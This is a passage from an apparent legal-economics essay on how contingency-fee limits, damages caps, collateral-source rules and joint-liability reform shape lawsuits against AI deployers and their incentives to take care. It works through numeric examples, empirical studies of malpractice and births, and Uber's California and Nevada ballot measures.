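A claim against an AI company might cost $400,000 to prove and have a 40% chance of winning. The money pays for experts to examine the system, for obtaining its logs and test records, and for the lawyer's time. At a 40% fee, the lawyer's expected payment is 16% of the award (0.4 × 0.4), so the award must exceed $2.5 million to cover the cost. At a 25% fee, the expected payment is 10%, and the award must exceed $4 million. A victim with a $3 million injury can therefore find a lawyer at the higher fee but not at the lower one.

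The table compares this claim with a routine car crash that costs $20,000 to prove and gives the victim a 90% chance of winning.

| Fee | Smallest award worth pursuing, AI claim | Smallest award worth pursuing, routine crash |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.5 million | $56,000 |
| One third | $3 million | $67,000 |
| 25% | $4 million | $89,000 |
| 20% | $5 million | $111,000 |

Cutting the fee from 40% to 25% raises the minimum recovery worth pursuing by 60% for both claims, which is $33,000 for the crash and $1.5 million for the AI claim. The odds of winning matter as much as the cost. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite figures from the legal scholar Herbert Kritzer showing that lawyers earned no fee in 42.9% of malpractice cases but only 3% of car-accident cases. A claim about how a model behaved is likely to be closer to malpractice, because it needs expert proof and the defendant will have its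 own experts. Even so, a fee limit often makes no difference, because many injuries do less than $2.5 million of harm and an AI claim for that amount would not be worth pursuing even at 40%.

A damages cap can also make the same case unprofitable for a lawyer. Suppose the $3 million injury consists of $1 million in economic losses and $2 million in noneconomic losses. With a 40% fee and no cap, the case is worth $480,000 to the lawyer, which covers the cost of bringing it. A $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages reduces the award to $1.5 million, and the case is then worth $240,000 to the lawyer. A 25% fee limit without a cap reduces the case's value to $300,000. Either reform alone is enough to leave the victim without a lawyer, and with both in force the case is worth $150,000.

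A higher cost of proof has the same effect as a lower fee, and the deployer partly controls that cost. If the company keeps poor logs or fights every request for documents, and the cost rises from $400,000 to $640,000, a lawyer on a 40% fee needs a $4 million award, just as if the state had limited fees to 25%. A rule requiring companies to disclose their incident records could lower the cost, and a drop from $400,000 to $250,000 would fully offset the 25% limit.

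The rule omits three factors that can lower the minimum award. Clients usually repay a lawyer's expenses from a successful award. If the whole $400,000 were such expenses, the minimum award would fall to $1.5 million at a 40% fee and $2.4 million at 25%, so the lower fee would still raise the minimum by 60%. Most claims also settle before trial, which saves much of the cost, though a defendant has little reason to offer a good settlement to a lawyer who can't afford a trial. Finally, one investigation of a flaw can serve everyone the flaw injured. If ten clients share the $400,000, each needs an award of only $250,000 at a 40% fee, or $400,000 at 25%.

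Lawyers' choice of cases also changes how a damages cap affects the deployer in the running example. When every victim claimed and won, a $1 million cap on total damages left the deployer paying for 55% of the harm. Now suppose each claim costs $400,000 to bring and has a 40% chance of winning. Without a cap, lawyers take only the severe cases, the one in ten that does $5.5 million of harm, and the deployer expects to pay for 22% of the total harm. With the cap, lawyers take no cases, so its expected liability is zero. Without the damages cap, a flat 25% or even 20% limit on fees would not change the deployer's expected liability, because the severe cases would still be worth bringing.

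### Sliding scales

Most state fee limits would not affect an AI company outside health care. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar list 18 states with limits, 13 of which apply them only to malpractice or professional negligence. Connecticut and New Jersey limit fees in injury suits generally. Michigan caps the fee at a third of the recovery in any contingency-fee case, and Oklahoma caps it at half. Oregon limits only the lawyer's share of punitive damages.

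Many of these statutes use a sliding scale, under which the lawyer's percentage falls as the award grows. New York's malpractice scale starts at 30% of the first $250,000 and drops to 10% of anything above $1.25 million. The lawyer whose case costs $400,000 to bring and has a 40% chance of winning needs a fee of $1 million to break even, which on this scale takes an award of $8.5 million. If the deployer in the running example were a New York hospital, lawyers would therefore decline even the $5.5 million cases against it. New Jersey's scale gives the lawyer about $812,000 from a $3 million award. A 40% chance of that fee is worth about $325,000, so the lawyer would decline that case too.

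A limit also affects how hard lawyers work on the cases they accept. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar give the example of a $1 million case in which a lawyer on a 40% fee can justify spending $300,000. At 20%, the same spending would lose money. A sliding scale weakens the incentive most for the highest part of a recovery, where the lawyer's percentage is lowest. Suppose another $50,000 of expert work would raise a settlement by $400,000. The client would want the work done, but a lawyer who keeps 10% of the increase would gain only $40,000, less than the work costs. Defendants know this and can hold to a low offer. In a case against an AI deployer, the extra expert work might be needed to show that a safer design was available.

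### What clients gain

Supporters of fee limits argue that clients should keep more of their compensation. On a $1 million award, cutting the fee from 40% to 25% raises the client's share from $600,000 to $750,000. *Changing the Medical Malpractice Dispute Process* (Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras, 2004) estimated the effect of California's limits on lawyers' fees in the 257 verdicts discussed above. At the time, California allowed lawyers 40% of the first $50,000, with the rate falling in steps to 15% of anything over $600,000. Compared with a standard fee of one third, this scale alone would have cut fees by 46%. The scale and the damages cap together cut them by 60%, from $140 million to $56 million.

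The cap reduced what defendants paid by 30%, but clients took home only 15% less because the fee scale offset about half of their loss from the cap. When the jury awarded $250,000 or less for noneconomic harm, the cap did not apply and clients took home 19% more. These figures assume that lawyers would have brought the same cases and won the same verdicts at either fee. They exclude victims who never found a lawyer, and Pace and colleagues warned that lower fees might make lawyers more selective.

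The reformers are also right that clients rarely shop around on price. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar examined the websites of 500 injury lawyers and found that only 4.4% gave any information about the usual fee. Lawyers charge nearly the same percentage despite wide differences in their quality and in the kinds of case they take, and the percentage has changed little over the decades. When lawyers have cut their costs, they seem to have kept the savings. Clients give the fee little attention because it comes out of money they don't yet have and may never get.

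Engstrom and Holland-Stergar nevertheless oppose limits. They argue that contingency-fee lawyers compete fiercely in ways other than price, such as advertising, and on average earn little more than lawyers who charge by the hour. A limit could therefore reduce the supply of lawyers, which it would not do if they earned large profits on every case. Under a uniform fee, clients with easy cases pay too much, while difficult cases barely cover their costs or find no lawyer. A flat limit would lower the fee for easy cases but leave more difficult cases without a lawyer. The difficult cases would include most claims that need technical proof about an AI system. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar would instead require lawyers to report the fee and outcome of each case, so that clients could compare firms.

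Reformers also expect fee limits to discourage weak claims, and the case-selection rule partly supports that expectation. With $4 million at stake and $400,000 in costs, a lawyer on a 40% fee will accept any case with more than a 25% chance of winning. If the fee is limited to 25%, the chance must exceed 40%. But a claim can have poor odds because the company did nothing wrong or because its negligence is hard to prove, and a fee limit screens out both kinds of claim.

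In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (2003), Helland and Tabarrok tested whether contingency fees encourage weak suits. They compared states in 1992 and followed malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees, rather than contingency fees, were associated with low-quality suits and slower settlements. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns money even from a hopeless case, while a lawyer on a contingency fee loses money on it. A limit that pushed clients towards hourly fees could therefore produce more weak suits, although few injured people can afford hourly fees.

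### Evidence on lawyers and claims

The most direct evidence that fee limits deter lawyers comes from a survey. In *Do Noneconomic Damages Caps and Attorney Fee Limits Reduce Access to Justice*, Garber, Greenberg and colleagues (2009) asked 965 plaintiffs' lawyers how likely they would be to accept hypothetical malpractice cases, all with merit. The lawyers were more willing to take a case when they expected to earn more per hour from it. From these answers, Garber and colleagues estimated that fee limits and damages caps both make it harder for victims of negligence to find a lawyer. However, the survey measured the lawyers' stated intentions rather than their actual decisions, and the lawyers had a financial interest in the subject.

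Two studies of real claims reached conflicting results. Danzon and Lillard (1983), in *Settlement Out of Court*, analysed 5,832 malpractice claims that insurers closed in 1974 and 1976, when many states were passing their first reforms. In their model, the victim drops the claim if the expected gain from a trial does not cover the cost. The parties settle if the least the victim would accept is below the most the defendant would pay. Otherwise they go to trial. Danzon and Lillard estimated that fee limits raised the share of claims dropped by 5 percentage points, reduced settlements by 9% and lowered the share of claims that reached a verdict from 6.1% to 4.6%. They concluded that, at least in marginal cases, lawyers had not been earning more than they needed to, because otherwise they could have accepted lower fees and worked just as hard.

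Some of the claims that victims dropped might have won in court. Danzon and Lillard's indirect estimates put their chance of winning at 39% to 53%, compared with 57% to 77% for the claims that settled. These estimates depend on assumptions about legal costs and bargaining, and a more direct method gave much lower chances for both groups.

Danzon then repeated the analysis with more data, covering 49 states from 1975 to 1984, and no longer found the effect. *The Effects of Tort Reforms on the Frequency and Severity of Medical Malpractice Claims* (Danzon, 1987) summarises the study and reports that damages caps reduced the average payment, but fee limits had no consistent effect on the average payment or the number of claims per doctor. Her fuller account of the same research, published in 1986, also reported no systematic effect on how often patients claimed.

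Engstrom and Holland-Stergar object that the study treated every fee limit alike. Oklahoma's 50% limit is above what most lawyers charge, so it should have no effect, and including such limits pulls the average effect towards zero. Danzon had too few examples of each type of limit to estimate their effects separately, and acknowledged that some might have had an effect. Many of the laws were also being challenged in court at the time. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the study could have missed an effect. No later study of actual claims has shown that strict limits reduce the number of claims. The case that they do rests on the survey, Danzon and Lillard's short-run estimates and the economics of price ceilings.

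This research covers access to lawyers and what happens to claims, but none of it measures accidents. *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending* (Stockley 2019), a review for the Congressional Budget Office, found no consistent evidence that fee limits change health spending, but few studies had examined the question, and spending is a poor measure of safety. Concluding that a fee limit would cause more accidents requires assuming that it leads lawyers to refuse cases no other lawyer will take, that the deployer notices its lower liability, and that it takes fewer precautions in response.

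If all of that holds, the running example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Victims dropped 43% of claims in Danzon and Lillard's sample. Raising that share by 5 percentage points and cutting settlements by 9% would reduce the average payment per claim by about a sixth, or somewhat less, since victims mostly drop small claims. Under strict liability, a deployer that had been paying for all the harm would cut its yearly spending on precaution from $7.82 million to $7.46 million, and its accidents would rise from 2 to 2.4. The $1 million damages cap caused a much larger change. This estimate leaves out claims that lawyers reject before filing, which could be the larger part of the effect for AI.

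### Uber's ballot measures

Companies that deploy AI have begun to seek fee limits. In March 2024 Uber backed a ballot initiative in Nevada that would have limited all contingency fees to 20%. More than 1,000 passengers were then suing the company over alleged sexual assaults in its vehicles. Lawyers who opposed the measure told the court that they would have to give up most of their clients. The Nevada Supreme Court blocked the initiative in January 2025 because it found the description for voters "deceptive and misleading", according to Engstrom and Holland-Stergar. The court did not decide whether a 20% limit would be lawful.

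If fees were capped at 20%, the $400,000 AI case would need an award of more than $5 million. The Nevada measure would have applied that cap to cases about chatbots and medical software as well as cars, although the dispute behind the measure had nothing to do with chatbots or medical software.

In October 2025 Uber proposed a constitutional amendment in California that covered all car crashes, not only those involving its own service. Victims would have kept at least 75% of what they recovered, leaving at most 25% for their lawyers. The amendment would also have limited the medical expenses victims could recover, but not what defendants could pay their own lawyers. The official fiscal estimate, published by the California Secretary of State (2026), projected savings for the state's trial courts that would depend partly on how far the number of crash cases fell. It also projected higher costs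 for Medi-Cal, the state's health program for low-income people, which recovers some of its spending from crash victims' compensation.

The measure may have left lawyers with less than 25% of a settlement. Jamie Court of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog and the trial lawyer Nick Rowley argued in a CalMatters opinion piece, *Uber's ballot measure would protect rideshare companies, not riders, from safety lapses*, that unpaid medical bills would also have come out of the lawyer's share. By their reading, a lawyer who won a $1 million settlement for a client with more than $250,000 in unpaid bills would have received nothing. If they are right, the measure would have made lawyers wary of representing the most badly injured clients, whose bills are highest.

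According to Axios' *Uber-backed ballot measure sparks car crash payout debate*, Consumer Watchdog also alleged that Uber backed the measure to make lawsuits harder before it introduced 20,000 self-driving cars over six years, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area. Uber denied this. Its spokesperson said the measure would not protect robotaxis from accountability, because victims could still sue for negligence or a defective product and only the division of the money would change.

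Uber's account of the legal right was accurate, but the right is worth little to a victim who can't find a lawyer. Whether the measure would have protected driverless cars more than other cars depends on what the victim has to prove. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, its recordings may prove fault at little expense, and a 25% fee would still cover the cost. If the victim must show that the software's design was defective, the claim looks more like the $400,000 case. The measure would have given the same protection to every other robotaxi operator and every ordinary driver, so nothing in its text suggests that it was aimed at driverless cars, though the text doesn't establish Uber's motives.

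The state's trial lawyers responded with their own initiative, which would have increased Uber's liability for sexual misconduct. CalMatters reported that each side had raised or set aside more than $75 million for the campaign by the time they agreed, in June 2026, to withdraw both measures in exchange for a new statute, SB 623. The legislature passed it on 25 June with no votes against (LegiScan, *CA SB623*, 2026), and the governor signed it the same day.

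### SB 623 and driverless rides

SB 623 limits what crash victims can recover for treatment from "lien-based" providers, who treat a patient now in return for payment from the eventual settlement. For crashes on or after 1 January 2027, a victim can usually recover no more than the 70th percentile of what providers in the area bill for the same service, according to a commercial database. If the provider has sold the debt to an investor, the victim can recover no more than the investor paid for it. Any charge above the limit is void, so the victim does not owe it. The law does not limit lawyers' fees, but it forbids lawyers to take payments for sending clients to these providers. It also requires ride-hailing companies to check their drivers' criminal records every year.

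The medical limit reduces the award, and so the lawyer's fee, which is a share of it. It should still affect access to lawyers much less than the abandoned initiative would have. In a law firm note, *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery*, Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues (2026) expected a fee limit to lead many injury firms to reconsider which cases they accept, and called it the most consequential change that the compromise avoided.

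The statute does not mention driverless vehicles. It applies the medical limit to claims "against a network company, its subsidiary, or an app-based driver" (GovBuddy, *SB 623*, 2026). Under the definition, which comes from an earlier law on app-based drivers, a network company is either a delivery platform or a company whose app connects passengers with "drivers using a personal vehicle" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *S.B. No. 623 Umberg & Papan. Automobile accidents*, 2026). A company that runs only its own driverless fleet is neither, so a passenger who sues it can recover medical costs under the ordinary rules.

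Uber is a network company because of its human drivers, and that status does not depend on which car a passenger gets. The statute defines an automobile accident as any accident that arises from the operation or use of a motor vehicle, and does not require the vehicle to have a driver or belong to one. By the statute's plain words, the limit therefore covers claims over a driverless ride booked through Uber's app, whether against Uber or against an Uber subsidiary that operates the car. It does not cover a claim against a separate company that built or runs the car, unless a court decides that the limit extends to other defendants sued in the same case as Uber.

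A court could read the law more narrowly, as protecting Uber only when it connects passengers with drivers. The legislature took its definition from a law about human drivers, and the sponsors described the bill as a reform of ride-hailing and medical liens. No court can have settled this yet, because the limit applies only to crashes from 2027 onward. Until one does, two passengers with the same injuries from the same model of driverless car may recover different sums for the same treatment, depending on which company's app they used to book the ride.

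## Collateral-source rules and shared liability

SB 623 limits what a crash victim can recover for certain medical bills. In most serious injuries, someone other than the victim, usually a health insurer, has already paid a large part of those bills. Under the traditional collateral-source rule, the jury does not hear about the insurance, and the defendant owes damages for the whole loss, including the part already paid.

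States have changed the collateral-source rule in two main ways. Some subtract the insurance payment from the award (an offset). Others let the jury hear about the payment and decide how much weight to give it. Eighteen states changed the rule in 1986 and 1987, and Elliott counted 23 that had reformed or abolished it by 2004.

### Who bears an insured loss

Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, who needs $300,000 of hospital care and loses $100,000 in wages. Health insurance pays for the care. The table shows who bears the $400,000 loss, excluding lawyers' fees. Subrogation is the insurer's right to recover what it has paid.

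| Rule | Robot company pays | Insurer bears | Pedestrian ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, no subrogation | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 ahead |
| Old rule, with subrogation | $400,000 | Nothing | Even |
| Offset, no subrogation | $100,000 | $300,000 | Even |
| Offset, insurer can recover from the company | $400,000 | Nothing | Even |
| Offset, insurer can recover only from the award | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 short |

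The first row illustrates the case for an offset. The pedestrian receives $300,000 of care and then an award that pays for the same care again. Critics of the old rule add that double compensation encourages lawsuits and gives potential victims less reason to be careful. Subrogation ends the overpayment and still makes the company pay in full, so in theory it is the better remedy. But Elliott notes that insurers often do not use it. They may struggle to show that an award covers the same loss as the insurance benefit, the administrative costs are high, and customers resent it.

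When insurance payments are offset against the award and the insurer has no right of subrogation, the company keeps the saving. In the running example, a deployer that paid for only a quarter of the harm cut its yearly spending on precaution from $7.82 million to $5.05 million, and its accidents rose from two to eight. The company can also end up paying nothing, because some cases become too small for a lawyer to take. If insurance had paid $350,000 of the loss, the award would be $50,000, but a lawyer charging a 40% fee would need an award above $56,000 to make even a routine crash case worthwhile.

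If a state has an offset but lets the insurer recover from the company, the company again pays for all the harm and nobody collects twice. If the insurer can recover only from the award, the pedestrian loses the money meant for lost wages. Legislatures usually try to prevent that loss. California's malpractice statute bars the insurer's claim, while Florida's general offset statute does not offset payments that an insurer has a right to reclaim.

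Offsets and noneconomic caps reduce different parts of an award, so together they can remove most of it. In the earlier example of the paralysed worker, a cap left the car company paying $4.5 million of a $7 million loss. If the worker's insurance covered $3 million of the economic loss, an offset would reduce the company's payment to $1.5 million, or 21% of the total loss.

There is little evidence on what collateral-source reform does by itself. In a study of car-injury claims included in Elliott's review, Browne and Puelz found that the reform lowered the value of claims but not the number of lawsuits. On safety, Courtemanche and Garuccio list four studies of births that found no effect and two that found some worse outcomes. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found more accidental deaths, excluding car crashes, after the reform.

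### Which medical bills the jury sees

Related laws concern the price of care. Hospitals often bill far more than they accept from insurers. Suppose a hospital bills $300,000 for treating a crash victim and accepts $120,000 as full payment. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*, Georgia juries used to see only the $300,000 because courts applied the collateral-source rule to exclude evidence of what the hospital had received.

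Georgia's SB 68, which took effect on April 21, 2025 (LegiScan, *GA SB68*, 2025), limits recovery to the "reasonable value" of necessary care. If the victim has health insurance, the jury sees both the $300,000 and the $120,000, even if the victim chose not to use the insurance. The text that the Georgia General Assembly (2025) adopted also covers lien-based treatment, the kind that SB 623 limits. The defendant can find out who referred the victim to the provider and, if the provider sold the debt, what the buyer paid for it.

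Florida's HB 837, enacted in March 2023, goes further. For bills already paid, the jury sees only the amount paid, which here would be $120,000. For unpaid bills, an insured victim can show what the insurer would pay plus the victim's own share. For an uninsured victim, the benchmark is usually 120% of what Medicare pays.

These laws weaken incentives much less than an offset does. A company that pays $120,000 still pays what the care cost, whereas an award based on the list price would have included $180,000 that nobody spent. JD Supra's *Georgia's Latest Efforts at Tort Reform* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers think victims should recover the full value of their care no matter who paid. The main objection on deterrence grounds is that an inflated award partly makes up for the victims who never sue.

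The victim may still end up with less than full compensation, because if the insurer reclaims its $120,000, the lawyer's fee on that sum has to come out of the rest of the award. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that Georgia's law apparently takes no account of insurers' subrogation rights, and predicts that the law's effect will depend on how courts interpret it. Georgia also changed its collateral-source rule in 1987, but according to Elliott that change was held unconstitutional in 1991.

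### When several parties are at fault

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one party that caused the harm, even one with a small share of the fault. That party can then sue the others for their shares, a claim called contribution. The usual reform makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Five states restricted joint liability in 1985 and 42 did by 2004, though only seven of these had abolished it completely. Many states keep it for defendants whose fault is above a threshold, typically half, while others keep it only for economic damages.

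AI accidents often involve several parties. Suppose a property-services company (the deployer) offers landlords a maintenance chatbot built on a model it rents from a developer. The chatbot wrongly tells a landlord that a gas boiler is safe to relight. The landlord ignores the smell of gas, and a tenant suffers burns, with total harm of $1 million. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to the deployer, 50% to the developer and 20% to the landlord.

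| Who can pay | Deployer pays, joint liability | Tenant bears, joint liability | Deployer pays, shares of fault | Tenant bears, shares of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $300,000 | Nothing | $300,000 | Nothing |
| Everyone but the developer | $800,000 | Nothing | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Only the deployer | $1 million | Nothing | $300,000 | $700,000 |

In the second row, some states would split the developer's share between the deployer and the landlord. If everyone can pay and contribution works, the rules give the same result. They differ when a party cannot be made to pay, for example because the developer is bankrupt, is a foreign group that released its model for free, or is protected from suit by statute. Under joint liability the remaining defendants cover the missing share, while under shares of fault the victim does not recover it. A 50% threshold for joint liability would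 not help the tenant here, because only the developer's share reaches it.

The rule also affects which model a deployer chooses. Under joint liability, a deployer may have to pay the developer's share of damages if the developer it rents from cannot, so it has a reason to prefer a solvent supplier or to test the model more thoroughly. If each defendant pays only for its own share of fault, the deployer can ignore the developer's finances. In many states it can also ask the jury to assign fault to a developer that is not in court, which reduces the deployer's share at the victim's expense.

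Suing the developer may not be worthwhile even if it has plenty of money. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* points out that causation is hard to prove when a model is hard to interpret, keeps changing through retraining and interacts with other software. Suppose proving the developer's fault would cost the tenant's lawyer an extra $400,000, with a 40% chance of success. At a 40% fee, the lawyer's expected fee from the developer's $500,000 share is $80,000, so the lawyer will leave the developer out. Under joint liability, the tenant could collect everything from the deployer, which has the logs and technical staff to pursue the developer.

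Software vendors commonly limit what they owe their customers, sometimes to the fees paid, and such a limit may prevent the deployer from recovering the developer's share. The limit does not bind the tenant, who never signed the contract. A deployer with such a contract therefore gains more from the reform than one whose supplier has agreed to cover its losses.

*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* generally favours joint liability where one party can monitor the others, as a main contractor monitors subcontractors, and liability in proportion to fault where the parties act independently. An AI deployer falls somewhere between these cases because it can choose the model and test its answers, but usually can't inspect how the developer trained it.

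When the user is also the victim, most states reduce the award by the user's share of fault, and many bar recovery if that share is too large. Florida's 2023 law introduced such a bar for victims who are more than half to blame, except in malpractice cases. A chatbot company therefore has a reason to show that a user ignored its warnings.

### A capped hospital and an uncapped vendor

Malpractice caps usually protect health-care providers but not the companies that sell them software. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour and the radiologist fails to check the scan. The patient suffers $1 million of economic loss and $2 million of noneconomic loss. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the hospital and 40% on the software vendor. State law caps the hospital's noneconomic damages at $500,000.

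Without the cap, the hospital's share would be $1.8 million. With it, the hospital pays $600,000 for economic loss and $500,000 for noneconomic loss.

| Rule | Hospital pays | Vendor pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | Nothing |
| Cap, shares of fault | $1.1 million | $1.2 million | $700,000 |
| Cap, joint liability | $1.1 million | $1.9 million | Nothing |

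The cap saves the hospital $700,000 under either rule. Under shares of fault the patient loses that money, and under joint liability the vendor pays it. American maritime law has a similar problem, because a statute lets some shipowners limit their liability. Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer, explains that the other defendants must then make up the shortfall. (The figures in the table assume that the vendor cannot recover more from the hospital than the cap allows. States may differ on this, and on whether a court applies the cap before or after dividing the damages.)

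When each defendant pays according to its share of fault, both the patient and the hospital benefit from blaming the software. If the jury moves ten percentage points of fault from the hospital to the vendor, the hospital saves $100,000 and the vendor pays $300,000 more, so the patient gains $200,000. The vendor would be the only party in court with a reason to argue that the radiologist should have caught the mistake.

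Joint liability makes the vendor pay for more than its share of the harm, while the hospital pays for less. That could be useful if the vendor can fix the fault for every hospital at once, but it does nothing to make the radiologist check the next scan. The parties could undo this result by contract. If the hospital had promised to cover the vendor's losses, it might still have to pay the $700,000.

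### How dividing fault changes care

When defendants share liability, it is unclear in theory whether making one of them pay less will make it less careful. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) starts from an older result by Landes and Posner. If courts can observe care and everyone knows the standard, joint liability leads every party to take due care. Each party expects the others to comply, so if it were careless, it would be the only negligent one and would owe the whole loss.

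Carvell and colleagues show that when courts cannot observe care well, each party should pay for the harm its own lapse added. That amount depends on how the precautions interact. If a radiologist checks every scan that a program reads, a tumour goes undetected only when both fail. If the missed tumour causes $1 million of harm, each lapse adds the full $1 million, given that the other party also failed. Each party should therefore pay $1 million, or $2 million in total. If courts instead divided the damages by fault, the two parties would pay only $1 million in total, which is too little to make both careful.

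Other accidents need only one mistake. If a program calculates a drug dose and a nurse sets the pump, a mistake by either could cause the full $1 million of harm. When both err, neither mistake adds to the harm the other would have caused alone. In other cases the harms are separate. The program's error might do $600,000 of damage and the hospital's delay another $400,000. Charging each party for its own part then gives both the right incentive, so the reform is an improvement. In the first two situations, neither rule is generally efficient, and we cannot predict from theory whether the reform will cause more accidents or fewer.

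### Currie and MacLeod's study of births

Currie and MacLeod tested this question on American births from 1989 to 2001. In their model, a doctor chooses how careful to be and whether to perform a procedure such as a caesarean section. The doctor's payoff is

B − H × α

where α is the probability of an error, H is the expected cost of liability after an error, and B is the benefit of the treatment to the doctor, including the fee and the effort saved by taking less care. H includes the costs of a lawsuit that insurance does not cover, such as a lost reputation. If H falls, the doctor takes less care and makes more errors.

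H also affects the choice of procedure. Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, but fear of liability discourages them from operating on a patient who hardly needs it, because the operation may be riskier for her than a normal delivery. A damages cap lowers H, so the model predicts more complications. If doctors already perform too many caesareans, it also predicts that they will perform even more.

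For joint liability, they wrote the doctor's expected liability as a mixture:

λ × cost of the doctor's own errors + (1 − λ) × cost of the hospital's errors

When λ is low, the doctor often pays for mistakes by nurses and other hospital staff, and the hospital often pays for the doctor's. Suppose each error costs $100,000. If λ is 0.6, an additional error costs the doctor $60,000. If reform raises λ to 0.9, it costs the doctor $90,000. But the doctor also pays less for other people's errors, so the doctor's total bill could stay the same or fall even though avoiding an error now saves the doctor more. The model therefore predicts that joint-liability reform will have the opposite effect to a cap.

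This prediction assumes that the reform raises λ, which Currie and MacLeod could not measure. If the hospital and the doctor had already divided liability efficiently through contribution or contract, the reform would change nothing.

They used a random tenth of the births in states that changed their tort laws, about 2.4 million in all. They counted a joint-liability reform only if it required a defendant to be at least half at fault before owing the full damages. The comparison allowed for differences between counties, national changes from year to year, and a separate trend in each state. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points.

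| Outcome | After a noneconomic cap | After joint-liability reform |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Preventable complications | +1.6 | −3.5 |
| Complications doctors could not prevent | −0.35 (not significant) | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Newborns with a low Apgar score | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |

Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding and fetal distress, occurred in 26.5% of births, so caps raised them by about 6% and joint-liability reform cut them by about 13%. Newborns' Apgar scores, a measure of health taken within minutes of birth, did not change after either reform. Neither reform affected complications that doctors could not prevent, such as breech births, which suggests that the other changes came from doctors' behaviour.

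Timing gives some further support. When a court strikes down a reform, the old law can apply to past injuries, so doctors who expect such a ruling should react before it comes. Preventable complications rose by 2.5 points in the year before courts struck down joint-liability reforms, but did not change significantly in the year before new reforms took effect.

The result for joint liability is more robust than the one for caps. It held when Currie and MacLeod left out each large state in turn, and when they excluded states whose laws applied only to malpractice. The effect of caps on complications became less certain when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. It also disappeared when they studied caps without accounting for the other reforms. They attributed this to states often adopting both caps and joint-liability reform, which had opposite effects. That is plausible, but it means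 the estimate for caps depends on separating the effects of laws that are often adopted together. Only seven states changed their joint-liability rules, so a few local events could still have influenced the joint-liability result.

Their model also predicted that collateral-source reform would act like a cap, since it reduces the award. Preventable complications rose by 1.1 points after the reform, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data are consistent with both no effect and a rise of up to about 10%.

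### Later tests

Most of the criticism has been about caesareans. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, by Frakes, used the same hospital records as his later study with Jena. Nearly 20 states in his data adopted a cap and kept it, while Currie and MacLeod had only two. He found almost no change in caesareans after caps, and his margin of error excluded the 1.2-point increase that Currie and MacLeod found. The rate of episiotomies, surgical cuts made during a vaginal birth, fell by 4.6 points, or 11%, and mothers spent about 4% less time in hospital. Apgar scores did not change, which suggests that some of the earlier care had been defensive.

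Frakes grouped joint liability reform with fee limits and other indirect reforms rather than testing it separately, so his study provides little evidence on the more striking half of Currie and MacLeod's findings.

Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2017), in *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?*, re-examined the same years and found that the earlier result depended on how researchers classified the 1.6% of births for which the method of delivery was unknown. Among births with a known method, tort reform had no significant effect on caesareans. This is a serious objection to the caesarean estimates for both reforms, but it does not affect the count of complications.

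An average effect of zero may also hide opposite effects on different groups. *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (Cano-Urbina and Montanera, 2023) found that collateral-source reform reduced caesareans by 4.75% among mothers who began prenatal care on time, while caps raised them by 7.59% among mothers who did not. The paper suggests that lower liability reduces unnecessary treatment for patients with good access to care and makes doctors more willing to treat those with poor access.

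The finding that joint-liability reform improves care has held up better. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results that show better obstetric outcomes after the reform, three that show no effect and none that show harm. One study found fewer injuries to mothers and babies, and another found improvements only in high-risk pregnancies. Some of the six are harder to interpret, such as a fall in fetal alcohol syndrome, which a rule about dividing damages could affect only indirectly, perhaps through better prenatal care.

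Evidence also comes from outside hospitals. Carvell and colleagues studied death certificates from 1981 to 2004 and found that accidental deaths fell after joint-liability reform. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and illegal drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. The fall was largest among young children and the elderly and grew with time. It was no greater for deaths in hospitals than for deaths elsewhere, so better treatment of accident victims probably does not explain it. Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect of the same reform. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to leaving out overdoses and allowing for separate trends in each state. Both choices are reasonable, but the result evidently depends a good deal on them.

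### What a deployer gains by reducing its fault

A reform that ties payment more closely to a defendant's own fault can thus increase care, even if the defendant pays less in total. The table shows how this could work for an AI deployer when an accident does $1 million of harm and the other company at fault cannot pay.

| Deployer's share of fault | Pays under joint liability | Pays under shares of fault | Pays with a 50% threshold |
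|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 million | $600,000 | $1 million |
| 40% | $1 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under joint liability for a $1 million loss, a deployer that reduces its share of fault from 40% to 10% saves nothing. It saves the full $1 million only if it eliminates its fault entirely. If liability is instead divided by share of fault, the same partial improvement saves $300,000. Joint liability therefore gives the stronger incentive to a company that can be confident of meeting the legal standard, while dividing liability by fault may give the stronger incentive to a company that can't. Many AI deployers can't be confident, because courts have not yet said what reasonable care requires of them. Where joint liability applies only above a 50% share of fault, companies also have a large incentive to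 stay just below that threshold.

This holds only if juries can tell whose lapse caused the harm. If they divide fault by guesswork, a deployer that takes more care will not reduce its share, and the reform will only lower what the deployer pays for accidents. Records of what the model produced, what the deployer changed and what the user saw would help juries divide fault more accurately.

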